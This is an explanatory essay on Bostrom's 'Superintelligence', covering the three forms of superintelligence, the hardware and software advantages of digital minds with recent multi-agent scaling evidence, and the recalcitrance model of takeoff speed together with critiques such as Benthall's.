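# Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence" on the forms of superintelligence and the speed of takeoff

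## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a philosophical study of how machines might come to exceed human intelligence and what would follow. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that far surpass the ablest people alive today "across many very general cognitive domains" (p. 52 of the first edition). Calculators and chess programs do not qualify because they outperform everyone only in narrow domains.

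The book builds on an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes the same loop in a single system, where each upgrade makes the system better at finding the next one.

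Many of Bostrom's examples involve whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular scanned brain. Emulation suits his argument because it needs no theory of intelligence. If the copy is good, it thinks as the original person did, and faster hardware makes it think faster. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that simulating every neuron would take about 10^17 operations a second. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and about 100 signals a second at every synapse, each carrying about five bits. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier estimated 10^14 by scaling up from the retina.

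### The three forms

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude (p. 53). Bostrom gives the example of an emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a brain, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis example is reasonable, since five hours at that speed equal 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without sleep. At a million times the speed of a brain, one working day equals about a thousand years. The 10,000-fold emulation would need about 10^21 operations a second on the 1998 estimate, or 10^18 on Moravec's.

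A faster mind does not speed up the rest of the world. To a mind running at 10,000×, a teacup that falls one metre takes about seventy-five minutes to land. (Bostrom writes "several hours", which would need a drop of more than five metres.) To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a signal to the far side of the globe takes some eighteen subjective hours, about as long as the flight takes a person. Bostrom therefore expects such minds to prefer digital objects to physical ones, and close collaborators to move into the same building (pp. 53–54). A participant in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book added a stricter limit in the discussion of this chapter (*Superintelligence 5*, 2014). A drug trial that has to follow patients for years will take years, however fast anyone can think about the results.

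Collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance "vastly outstrips" that of any current cognitive system in many very general domains (p. 54). Firms and academic fields are familiar but much weaker forms of collective intelligence. They do well when a job splits into parts that different people can do at the same time and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. As an example on the required scale, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population (p. 56). With 7 billion people on Earth, MegaEarth has 7 × 10^15. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre turns up at least once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, compared with 0.7 on Earth.

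The general definition of superintelligence compares a system with the best individual minds, while the definition of collective superintelligence compares it with everything that now exists, including humanity as a whole. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation. The 2014 book allows groups to qualify but sets the threshold high enough to exclude present ones. A 50% rise in world population would not meet it (p. 55). A participant in the reading group found this strange, since it is hard to build an argument on a threshold that changes with the kind of system and the date. The complaint is a good one, though chapter 4 avoids the problem by fixing its baselines to 2014 (p. 63). Meeting the threshold would not make a group wise. Bostrom describes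 an organization that can invent most technologies but neglects the precautions on which its survival depends (pp. 55–56).

Quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter" (p. 56). Bostrom describes its intelligence as at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees (p. 57). Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, so neither computing power nor numbers seems to explain what humans can do. People with congenital amusia cannot recognize a simple tune but otherwise think normally, which suggests that some talents depend on dedicated circuitry. There may be other talents for which no human has the circuitry.

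The animal comparison is weaker than it looks, because even a small, isolated band of hunter-gatherers inherits, through language, what many earlier generations learned. Bostrom cites the skills of such bands as a sign that human ability does not rest mainly on numbers, but this inheritance makes each band a large collective spread out over time. He concedes the inheritance in a footnote, and a reading-group participant stressed it in a comment.

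### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom calls the three forms of superintelligence equivalent "in a practically relevant sense" (p. 52). The claim depends on his distinction between a system's direct reach, which is what it can do as it is, and its indirect reach, which is what it can do after first building other kinds of system. A superintelligence of any form could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach (p. 58).

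The same reasoning applies to present-day humans. Bostrom notes that if people can eventually build some form of superintelligence, their indirect reach is equal too. In this sense, an emulation sped up a million-fold is equivalent to the university department that might one day produce it. Bostrom groups the three forms more closely with one another than with humans because any one of them could create the others sooner than humans could create the first. The equivalence therefore concerns what a system can eventually achieve, while the practical difference is how soon it can do so, which depends on the speed of takeoff, the subject of his next chapter.

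The three forms are harder to rank by direct reach, and Bostrom doubts that a definite ordering exists. Other things being equal, speed suits tasks with many steps that must be done in sequence, and a collective suits tasks that can be divided or that need many perspectives. He considers quality the most capable form "in some vague sense" (p. 58). For example, he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. He suggests that quality superintelligence, or perhaps speed superintelligence, may be able to solve some problems that no loosely organized collective could. He expects these problems to have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that can be checked separately. Some problems in art and strategy, and perhaps in science, may be of this kind.

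AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* applies Bostrom's scheme to companies. Companies lack speed, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. They also lack quality, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. The claim about speed is close to certain, but the claim about physicists is an untested guess.

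### Can a fast mind do the work of a group?

An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed does as much thinking in a year as 10,000 people. Grace suggested in *Superintelligence 5* that the fast mind can do anything the comparable group can, at least as well. The group needs a task that can be divided, loses effort to communication, and has no member who works faster than one person. In her example of looking up a fact online, someone ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one person would. Groups have more varied knowledge and approaches, but Grace answers that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

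That answer works only if the fast mind can retain what it learns. Ten thousand specialists can hold ten thousand specialisms at once, but Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence requires no advantage over a human mind except speed. An emulation with one person's memory would have time to study every field but could remember no more than the person it was copied from. Notes would help, but it would constantly have to look things up. Grace's ordering seems right for long sequential reasoning but unproven for problems that require keeping many fields in mind at once.

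Another doubt about MegaEarth is whether more scientists would produce more science. Phil Goetz argued in the reading group that they mostly would not. Europe produced Newton when it had under 200 million people in 1700, and Athens in Aristotle's day had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals. Goetz had counted the advances in four lists of significant discoveries and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientific journals grew by about the same factor, and he guessed that the number of scientists did too, which leaves total recognized output flat. He attributed this to limited attention. A field of N researchers can read only some fixed multiple of N papers a year, and readers choose papers that others already cite, so most of what a larger field produces goes unnoticed.

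Other participants blamed the exhaustion of easy problems. One, who had worked on graphene, recalled that the first experiments on it were simple and won a Nobel Prize, but within a few years a publishable paper required stacking flawless layers of two materials and wiring them up without a short circuit. Goetz's account seems to imply that science would keep up its present pace if it were cut back to its size in 1700, which the same participant thought very doubtful. Another reply was that people think of Newton's Europe and Aristotle's Athens because those places had Newton and Aristotle. At Bostrom's minimum rate, a population of 200 million would have about a one in fifty chance of including a Newton, and people remember the populations that did. Goetz had not published his figures, and one commenter observed that all the proposed explanations fit the same historical counts.

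On either account, a million times the people would produce far less than a million times the science. The MegaEarth argument still holds if the gain is much smaller than expected, since even a thousandth of it is a thousandfold gain. The argument would fail if Goetz's strongest claim were true, that adding scientists now accomplishes roughly nothing, but the question about 1700 makes that claim hard to believe. The attention bottleneck also comes from the limits of human readers. Digital minds might pass knowledge to one another directly, an advantage Bostrom lists at the end of chapter 3.

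### Can speed make up for quality?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that computers that merely get faster need not become smarter than people, just as a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Everitt and colleagues, who report the argument, give two replies. The first, which they take from Kaj Sotala, is that powerful mental representations may let a machine overtake people in quality as well as speed. The second is that a brain emulation starts from a human mind, which can already play chess.

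Walsh's example of a sped-up dog does little harm to Bostrom's scheme, which also separates speed from quality and defines speed superintelligence as the ability to do everything a human can do, but much faster. The example is more useful for thinking about indirect reach, meaning what a mind could achieve by first building a better one. A dog sped up a million-fold still could not do research, so it would never build anything better than itself. A person can do research, and the reply from emulation shows that a sped-up mind could start with that ability. It leaves open whether a fast mind with ordinary human limits would manage to build a qualitatively better one.

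The reading group asked whether a quality superintelligence might be only a very fast human, since a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, given long enough. The best answer was that someone still has to choose the computation. A monkey with an extremely fast computer would know what it wanted but not how to use the computer to get it. Another participant proposed, as a working test, that steady gains in speed shorten every task steadily, while gains in quality can make particular tasks feasible all at once. Even this test is sometimes unclear in computer science. Replacing a search that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n makes a program run about 50,000 times faster on a million items, which could be called a gain in either speed or quality.

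Current AI systems allow a rough test of what extra thinking time can do, because a model can spend more or less computation on a question before answering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This is what one would expect if extra time does not make up for a missing ability.

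"Missing" may be too strong, though, because the five best models solved every family of related questions when allowed four attempts. Their sight was unreliable, and they averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the mix of errors partly reflects that choice.

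Counting looks more like a real gap. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models given three attempts at each counting question solved 16.0% of them on average, and 61.8% of the counting questions were not solved by any model. *TuringSpace* (2026) covers spatial puzzles that models solve by acting on a screen. Models still misread the scene when they could see the results of their own moves, and these errors caused 85 of 129 failures on tasks with such feedback. Using a better model did help. Out of 375 attempts each, GPT-6 Astra failed 97 and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and perception errors made up 39 of the 56 extra failures. For vision, at least, more time and more attempts have been poor substitutes for better perception.

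Mathematics is much harder to interpret in these terms. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen cut the exponent to about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it to just above 2.37, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. Early in October 2026 an internal OpenAI model lowered it to 9/4. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint with a proof, partly machine-checked, that 9/4 is the exact value. Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that if the proof holds, the long-standing conjecture that the true value is 2 is false.

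A machine could have found the proof in any of three ways, and the finished proof would look the same in each case. It could have worked faster, following in days a line of argument that would take a person years. It could have run many copies of itself that tried different constructions and threw out the failures. Or it could have had an idea that no person would have had.

Unlike the problems that Bostrom puts out of a loose collective's reach, a proof consists of steps that others can check one at a time, so a large enough collective could have found this one without an advantage in quality. There is also some evidence against quality superintelligence in his full sense, a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees, because people followed the argument quickly. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had written up the October method for human readers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication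 in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. A smaller advantage in quality remains possible, since following an argument is much easier than finding it.

The November paper also gives Goetz some support. On the way to its main result, the model proved a lower bound for "element distinctness", the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different, which settled a question open since the 1970s. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI noticed this until two outside mathematicians read the proof.

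To learn which form of intelligence produced the theorem, someone would have to vary one form at a time. They could give an older model ten thousand times the running time, or run ten thousand copies of it, and see whether it finds the proof.

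## The advantages of digital minds over brains

Chapter 3 ends with a list of ten advantages of digital minds over biological ones, five in hardware and five in software (pp. 59–61). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list in full. Bostrom does not match the advantages to his three forms of superintelligence, so the last column below is an interpretation.

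| Advantage | Brains | Machines | Form it mainly feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component speed | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz | Processors run at about 2 GHz | Speed |
| Signal speed | At most 120 m/s | Up to 300,000,000 m/s | Speed; quality, by allowing larger single minds |
| Number of components | Just under 100 billion neurons | Expandable to warehouse size and beyond | Quality, collective |
| Storage | Four or five items in working memory | Expandable | Quality |
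| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Noisy neurons, fatigue within hours, decay within decades | Precise parts, no fatigue, millions of possible sensors | All three |
| Editability | Experiments are slow and risky | Easy to vary and test | Quality |
| Duplicability | Slow, and each child starts helpless | Fast, with skills intact | Collective |
| Goal coordination | Members want different things | Copies can share one goal | Collective |
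| Memory sharing | Years of teaching | Exchange of files | Collective |
| New modules | Dedicated circuitry for sight and language | Equivalents for programming or engineering | Quality |

Some of the underlying figures are very uncertain. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. In a footnote he gives an upper bound a million times higher, which assumes one bit per synapse (p. 272). Computers can store more than a brain on either figure, since 125 terabytes fits on a few hard drives.

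Signal speed limits how large a mind can be while still working as one unit. If any two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain has to be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. The human brain is roughly eighty times smaller than the biological limit, so the skull and the body's energy supply probably constrain its size more than slow axons do.

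### Component speed and thinking speed

A 2 GHz processor completes ten million cycles between two firings of a neuron at its peak rate. A mind built from such processors would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a brain, because billions of neurons work at the same time. Bostrom estimated in 1998 that a brain performs about 10^17 operations a second. A processor that completes one operation per cycle performs 2 × 10^9, so it would need about nineteen months to do what a brain does in one second. On Moravec's lower estimate of 10^14, it would need about fourteen hours. Matching the higher estimate would take fifty million such processors.

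Component speed helps most with long chains of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Anything a brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred such steps (p. 59), while the processor could run up to two billion in a second. An emulation could approach the maximum speedup of ten million times only if every neuron had its own fast hardware and signals travelled between neurons fast enough. Light travels about 2.5 million times faster than the fastest axon signals, so in a machine the size of a brain, signal speed would limit the speedup more than component speed would.

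Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), a forerunner of Bostrom's list, uses Amdahl's law to examine how much parallel hardware can speed up a task. If a fraction f of the task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). When f is 99%, a thousand processors give a 91-fold gain, and the gain can't exceed 100-fold however many are added. Extra parallel hardware can still handle larger problems in the same time. Sotala suggests that it might work like a bigger working memory, letting a mind consider more things at once. In Bostrom's terms, this might improve the mind's quality even if it didn't increase its speed.

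### A billion copies for an hour

To illustrate memory sharing, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program that periodically synchronize their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any copy learned in the previous hour (p. 61). Together the copies gain a billion hours of experience every hour, which is 500,000 working years at 2,000 hours a year. A profession with 500,000 members takes a year to accumulate as much experience, and no member ever knows more than a small fraction of what the others have learned.

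The total of 500,000 years counts hours spent, and the copies would learn less than it suggests because much of their learning would overlap. By a formula from survey statistics, N sources with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent sources. At a correlation of 0.01, a billion copies are equivalent to about a hundred independent ones, and the 500,000 years shrink to a hundred hours. That is close to a worst case, because it treats the copies as all working on the same question. Copies that each repaired a different machine or read a different archive would overlap far less, and the gain would then depend on finding a billion different things worth learning.

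Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied the formula to groups of language models. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debating copies of a small model produced no more variety in their answers than one copy. The copies agreed almost completely before the debate began, with a correlation of 0.97. On open-ended arithmetic, the correlation started at 0.51 and rose to 0.78 once the copies had seen one another's answers. Only mixing different models raised the limit on variety, which a population of identical copies cannot do. However, the models were far less capable than the best available, and questions with one right answer leave little room for useful variety.

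Minds also need a common format to share memories directly. Bostrom says first-generation emulations would lack one, since each brain represents what it knows in its own way (pp. 46, 61). Two copies of the same emulation would start out identical, but each would store new memories by changing its own connections. Their makers would probably not know how to add one copy's changes to another without disturbing the rest of that copy's connections. Such emulations would have to teach one another in words, as people do, only faster. Memory sharing is therefore an advantage mainly for designed AI, although emulations are Bostrom's clearest examples of fast minds.

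### Lawrence on computing and communicating

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence is communication. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) defines an "embodiment factor", computing power divided by communication bandwidth. He estimates that a person performs about 10^18 operations a second and communicates about 100 bits a second through speech or reading, a ratio of 10^16. A desktop computer with 10^10 operations a second and a gigabit connection has a ratio of 10.

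In a talk, *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, he expressed the ratio as time. A computer would need a couple of minutes to communicate everything it computes in one second, while a person would need 15 billion years. *The Atomic Human* (Lawrence, 2025) gives 20 minutes and 5 billion years. Nobody knows the brain's computing power well enough to settle the human figure, but no plausible estimate would bring it close to the computer's.

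Lawrence argues that this bottleneck shaped human intelligence, because people who can share so little of what they think have to model one another. He describes someone who comes home to a partner whose mother has just died and, without a word, makes her favourite hot drink. She understands the gesture from the sound of the kettle. If this kind of emotional intelligence comes from narrow communication, a machine may be unable to have it without the same limitation. Improving one aspect of intelligence might make another worse, in which case no machine could beat people at every aspect. Lawrence therefore doubts that Bostrom's concept of superintelligence is coherent, and he complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence.

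The objection is less serious because Bostrom requires only that a superintelligence greatly outperform people in many very general domains, so it could still do worse in some. A machine could also limit communication with part of itself to a narrow channel if that turned out to be useful. Lawrence's numbers strengthen the case for memory sharing. He adds that an intelligence able to share all its thoughts would hardly be distinct from those it shared them with, which is close to Bostrom's suggestion that a sufficiently integrated collective becomes a single mind (p. 56).

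Language models that communicate in text are much more "locked in" than Lawrence's desktop computer. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. The model therefore performs roughly 10^10 operations per bit, which is a billion times Lawrence's ratio for computers and a millionth of his ratio for people.

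### How output grows with copies

Duplicability is the software advantage most evident in present AI systems. A new copy of a language model starts with everything the model learned in training, and the number of copies depends only on the available hardware. However, the benefit of extra copies is much less impressive than the ease of making them.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave teams of identical agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access. On the five hardest tasks in the benchmark, one agent passed an average of 19.31% of the tests, 32 agents passed 26.52%, and 128 passed 28.78%. On one of these, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024, so the largest team failed about a third fewer tests than the single agent. Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, eight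 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the ninety-minute check, while 128 agents, sixteen times as many, had done so by the half-hour check, about a third of the time.

These teams used more computing power as they grew. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) held computing power fixed across 260 configurations. Compared with a single agent, the best team did 80.8% better on financial analysis that could be split into parts, and the worst did 70.0% worse on planning in which each step depended on earlier ones. This fits Bostrom's view of which tasks suit a collective. Extra agents also tended to lower performance where a single agent already scored above 45%. However, holding computing power fixed is a harsh test of duplication, since the point of copying is to use more hardware. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports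 that the multi-agent version of Claude Research, a research tool, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent.

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that performance peaks and then declines as a discussion group grows from one agent to eight. Their samples were small. On abstract algebra, with 17 questions asked three times each, one model got 31 of 51 answers right with two agents, 37 with four and 33 with eight. A difference of four answers is weak evidence of where the peak lies. The models were also old, and every agent had to read the whole conversation, an arrangement that larger systems avoid.

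The benefit of adding agents can also vary between similar problems. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), agents that shared their findings beat isolated agents with the same instructions and tools. On the first of two physics problems, the best score rose from 7.06 for a swarm of five to 10.76 for a swarm of 48. On the second, the larger swarm did no better, with a best score of 16.05 against 16.29 for the smaller one, but it first scored above 5 in half an hour, while the smaller swarm took 1.6 hours. With so few runs, some of these differences may be due to chance.

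### Sharing and coordination among copies

Agents already pool some of what they learn. In the system built by Zhan and colleagues, each agent writes short entries about facts it has confirmed and approaches that have failed. The others receive each entry the next time they use one of the system's shared tools, which is usually much sooner than Bostrom's hourly exchange. But they receive only what the first agent wrote down, and they have to read it. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, do not change, so an agent cannot pass on a skill that it cannot put into words. Kim and colleagues also treat the information lost when agents compress what they know into messages as an unavoidable drawback of teamwork. A developer could train a new model on the records of thousands of agents, which would be closer to what Bostrom describes, but the agents already at work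 would not benefit.

Bostrom's "copy clan" is a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which he expects to avoid the coordination problems of human groups (p. 61). According to Sotala, the main benefit is that identical minds with no self-interest would have no reason to leave the work to others. Members of a large human group do have a reason, because each person's contribution makes almost no difference to the result. Copying alone does not guarantee cooperation, and Sotala warns that copies of an emulated person might cooperate no better than people do now.

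Agents that share a goal must still decide who does what and whether the work is right. Zhan and colleagues' agents ran on the same model with the same prompt, apart from an identification number, yet they claimed overlapping tasks and had to negotiate. Several agents approved a piece of code before another found a case that broke it. In the team of 1,024, some agents specialized in merging other agents' code. An agent with code to merge would message several of them, hand the work to the first that replied and cancel the other requests.

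The overhead of this coordination can grow quickly. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that as teams of agents grew, their code output rose less than proportionally and their public messages more than proportionally. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that a structured team, which restricts who talks to whom, can limit this overhead. Agents' work also needs checking. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their results. Gusev and Bernal Neira report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that their agents produced drafts and formal proofs in five fields within weeks, and that review became scarcer than production. Present copies therefore have one of the copy clan's advantages, little reason to shirk or compete, but they still face many of the ordinary problems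 of working in a group.

### The logical status of the list

None of these results much weakens Bostrom's claim about how capable machines could eventually become. He says in a footnote that the argument succeeds even if some of the advantages are illusory, as long as at least one is large enough (p. 273). The measured drawbacks are also specific to particular models and ways of organizing them, and may shrink with better designs.

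The same reasoning doesn't show how quickly machines would gain these advantages. Even if components could become ten million times faster, machines might take a week or a century to exploit the gain. Sotala thought the pace would depend largely on how hardware improves and how easily digital minds can be modified, whether by people or by themselves. Bostrom calls the advantages ultimately attainable "enormous" and treats how rapidly machines could realize them as a separate question (p. 61).

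## Optimization power, recalcitrance and the speed of takeoff

Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* is about how quickly a machine would go from roughly human-level intelligence to strong superintelligence, a transition Bostrom calls the takeoff. He separates how long the takeoff lasts from when it starts. Someone could consistently believe that human-level machines are a century away and that the first one will become superintelligent within a week of reaching that level (p. 63).

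### Landmarks and classes

Takeoff starts when a machine reaches the human baseline, the general intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information and technology available in developed countries. The civilization baseline is the combined ability of all humanity. Bostrom fixes both at their 2014 levels, so later improvements in people or their tools do not change them. Takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. A machine that greatly outperforms the best individual minds is already a superintelligence by the definition in chapter 3, but its takeoff may be far from complete.

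During takeoff the system may also pass the crossover, the point beyond which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by their length (pp. 63–64):

| Class | Duration | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try several approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond with existing systems, with little time to build new ones |
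| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond what they had prepared in advance |

The table has a gap between days and months, which chapter 5 partly fills by counting weeks as fast (p. 78). Bostrom admits that a fast or moderate takeoff would have no precedent, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He still considers such a takeoff more likely than a slow one (p. 77).

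### The equation

Bostrom's argument starts from a simple equation (p. 65):

dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how quickly it grows. O is optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. If 100 engineers raise a system's score by 10 points in a year, recalcitrance is 10 engineer-years per point. If 200 engineers gain only another 10 points the next year, recalcitrance has doubled to 20.

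Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms. A participant in the reading group wondered why it should be a quotient. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the inverse of responsiveness, so the equation is true by definition. It can't be used to predict anything without further claims about how optimization power and recalcitrance will change. Doubling the effort doesn't always double the progress, although the equation is easy to misread that way. If the extra engineers get in one another's way, recalcitrance depends on the size of the team as well as on how hard the remaining improvements are.

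Optimization power has three sources: the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. The world's share includes only work that helps this system, so it is close to zero for a completely isolated project (p. 274). Bostrom expects the total to rise in two phases. At first, a promising system attracts more researchers, money and computers. After crossover, every gain in the system's ability adds directly to the effort put into its next improvement (p. 74).

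The account of the first phase assumes that extra funding speeds up research. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, looked for this effect in renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis. She found surprisingly little relationship between funding and the measures of progress, some of which were almost straight lines. Another participant replied that the technology was immature, and that funding had been much more effective in genome sequencing, where several promising methods were ready to use. One or two examples can't settle the question, but they show that a surge of interest doesn't always speed up progress.

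### Crossover

Grace illustrates crossover with Google. Suppose its search engine becomes 10% faster to use. Google's employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time on searches, so the company saves 0.05% of its labour and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Further speedups would not help much, because even instant search could save no more than 0.5%. To approach crossover, Google would have to provide most of what its employees need, such as organizing their thoughts and driving them to work. Improving all of those services by 10% might then make the employees nearly 10% more productive.

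Crossover therefore depends on how many of its inputs a project supplies itself, and rapid growth does not guarantee it. As Grace points out, even a huge project might still rely on innovations from the rest of the world, which could be growing quickly too. The level needed for crossover rises as outsiders contribute more, while the threshold for strong superintelligence is fixed, so a system could in principle reach strong superintelligence first.

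### Bostrom's two worked cases

Bostrom works through two cases in a sidebar, Box 4 (pp. 75–76). In the first, recalcitrance is a constant k and all the optimization power comes from the system, so that O = I. The equation becomes dI/dt = I/k, so intelligence grows exponentially as I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Intelligence doubles every 0.69k. A thousandfold gain takes 6.9 years if k is a year, and 6.9 days if k is a day.

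In the second case, outsiders supply a constant effort c before crossover, and the system's capacity I doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance R must halve whenever capacity doubles. Bostrom therefore sets R = 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. With time in months, c is ln 2/18, or about 0.0385.

At crossover the system contributes as much as the outsiders do, so I = c. From then on both contributions count:

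dI/dt = (c + I)I

Solving this equation shows that capacity reaches m times its crossover level after 18 × log₂(2m/(m + 1)) months. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months instead of 18. A thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months (Bostrom gives 17.9), compared with about 15 years if outsiders had continued alone. As m increases, the time approaches 18 months, so the formula gives infinite capacity at 18 months.

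By Bostrom's own classes, this is a moderate takeoff. It would remain one if the earlier stretch from the human baseline to crossover added a few years, which Box 4 leaves out. The most dramatic growth is also the least believable. All growth beyond a thousandfold takes place in the last 19 hours, and Bostrom expects the model to fail as the system nears physical limits, if not sooner. (He writes that recalcitrance would then cease to be constant, but in this example it has been falling throughout.)

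The result depends heavily on the assumption that outside effort was constant. Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote that investment in chipmaking rose over the years, and suggests that advances in software make an 18-month doubling per unit of input more plausible (p. 274). If effort had instead doubled as often as capacity did, recalcitrance would have been constant, and the second case would turn into the first, with exponential growth that never becomes infinite.

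### How much the shape of recalcitrance matters

A simple extension of Box 4, which is not in the book, shows how sensitive the outcome is. Let the system supply all the optimization power, so that O = I, and let recalcitrance be I^ρ. A negative ρ means that improvement becomes easier as intelligence grows, and a positive ρ means that it becomes harder. The equation is then dI/dt = I^(1 − ρ). Starting from I = 1, growth takes the following times, in arbitrary units:

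| ρ | Recalcitrance when intelligence doubles | Growth | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves | Infinite at time 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | Stays the same | Exponential | 0.69 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Quadratic | 0.83 | 61 | 1,998 |
| 1 | Doubles | Linear | 1 | 999 | 999,999 |

The top row agrees with a general formula in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) for when this kind of feedback reaches infinity. The first doubling takes between half a unit and one unit in every row, while the thousandfold gain takes from 1 to 999 units. Someone who saw only the first doubling would find it very hard to tell which row they were in.

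The length of the time unit also matters, because Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they take rather than by the shape of the growth curve. If the unit is a year, constant recalcitrance gives a moderate takeoff and ρ = 0.5 gives a slow one. If it is a day, even linear growth produces a thousandfold gain in less than three years.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists divide recalcitrance into two effects. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so progress rises with the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, at a rate β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and intelligence stands for how efficiently it uses them, then ρ = β − λ. Growth reaches infinity if λ is larger than β, and is exponential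 if they are equal, so the kind of growth depends on the values of λ and β for AI research.

### Benthall's objection

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Sebastian Benthall argues that there would be no intelligence explosion if recalcitrance rose along with intelligence. He assumes that both optimization power and recalcitrance grow linearly with intelligence, I, so that dI/dt = (pI + q)/(rI + s), where p, q, r and s are positive constants. As I becomes large, q and s become negligible and the rate approaches p/r, so growth becomes linear, as in the bottom row of the table. He thinks rising recalcitrance is plausible because a system might find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

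Benthall mistakenly writes that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance could increase with intelligence. Bostrom notes that people often make the easiest improvements first, which leads to diminishing returns (p. 66). He adds that progress can also become easier again, as a jigsaw puzzle does near the end. He later claims that takeoff could be fast even with moderately increasing recalcitrance, if optimization power grows quickly enough (pp. 73–74).

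Bostrom and Benthall disagree mainly about how steeply recalcitrance rises with intelligence. Benthall's algebra is correct, but growth is linear only if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If it rises with the square root of intelligence (ρ = 0.5), growth still accelerates. This supports Bostrom only in part, because a thousandfold gain then takes almost nine times as long as with constant recalcitrance. Benthall says his argument is not decisive.

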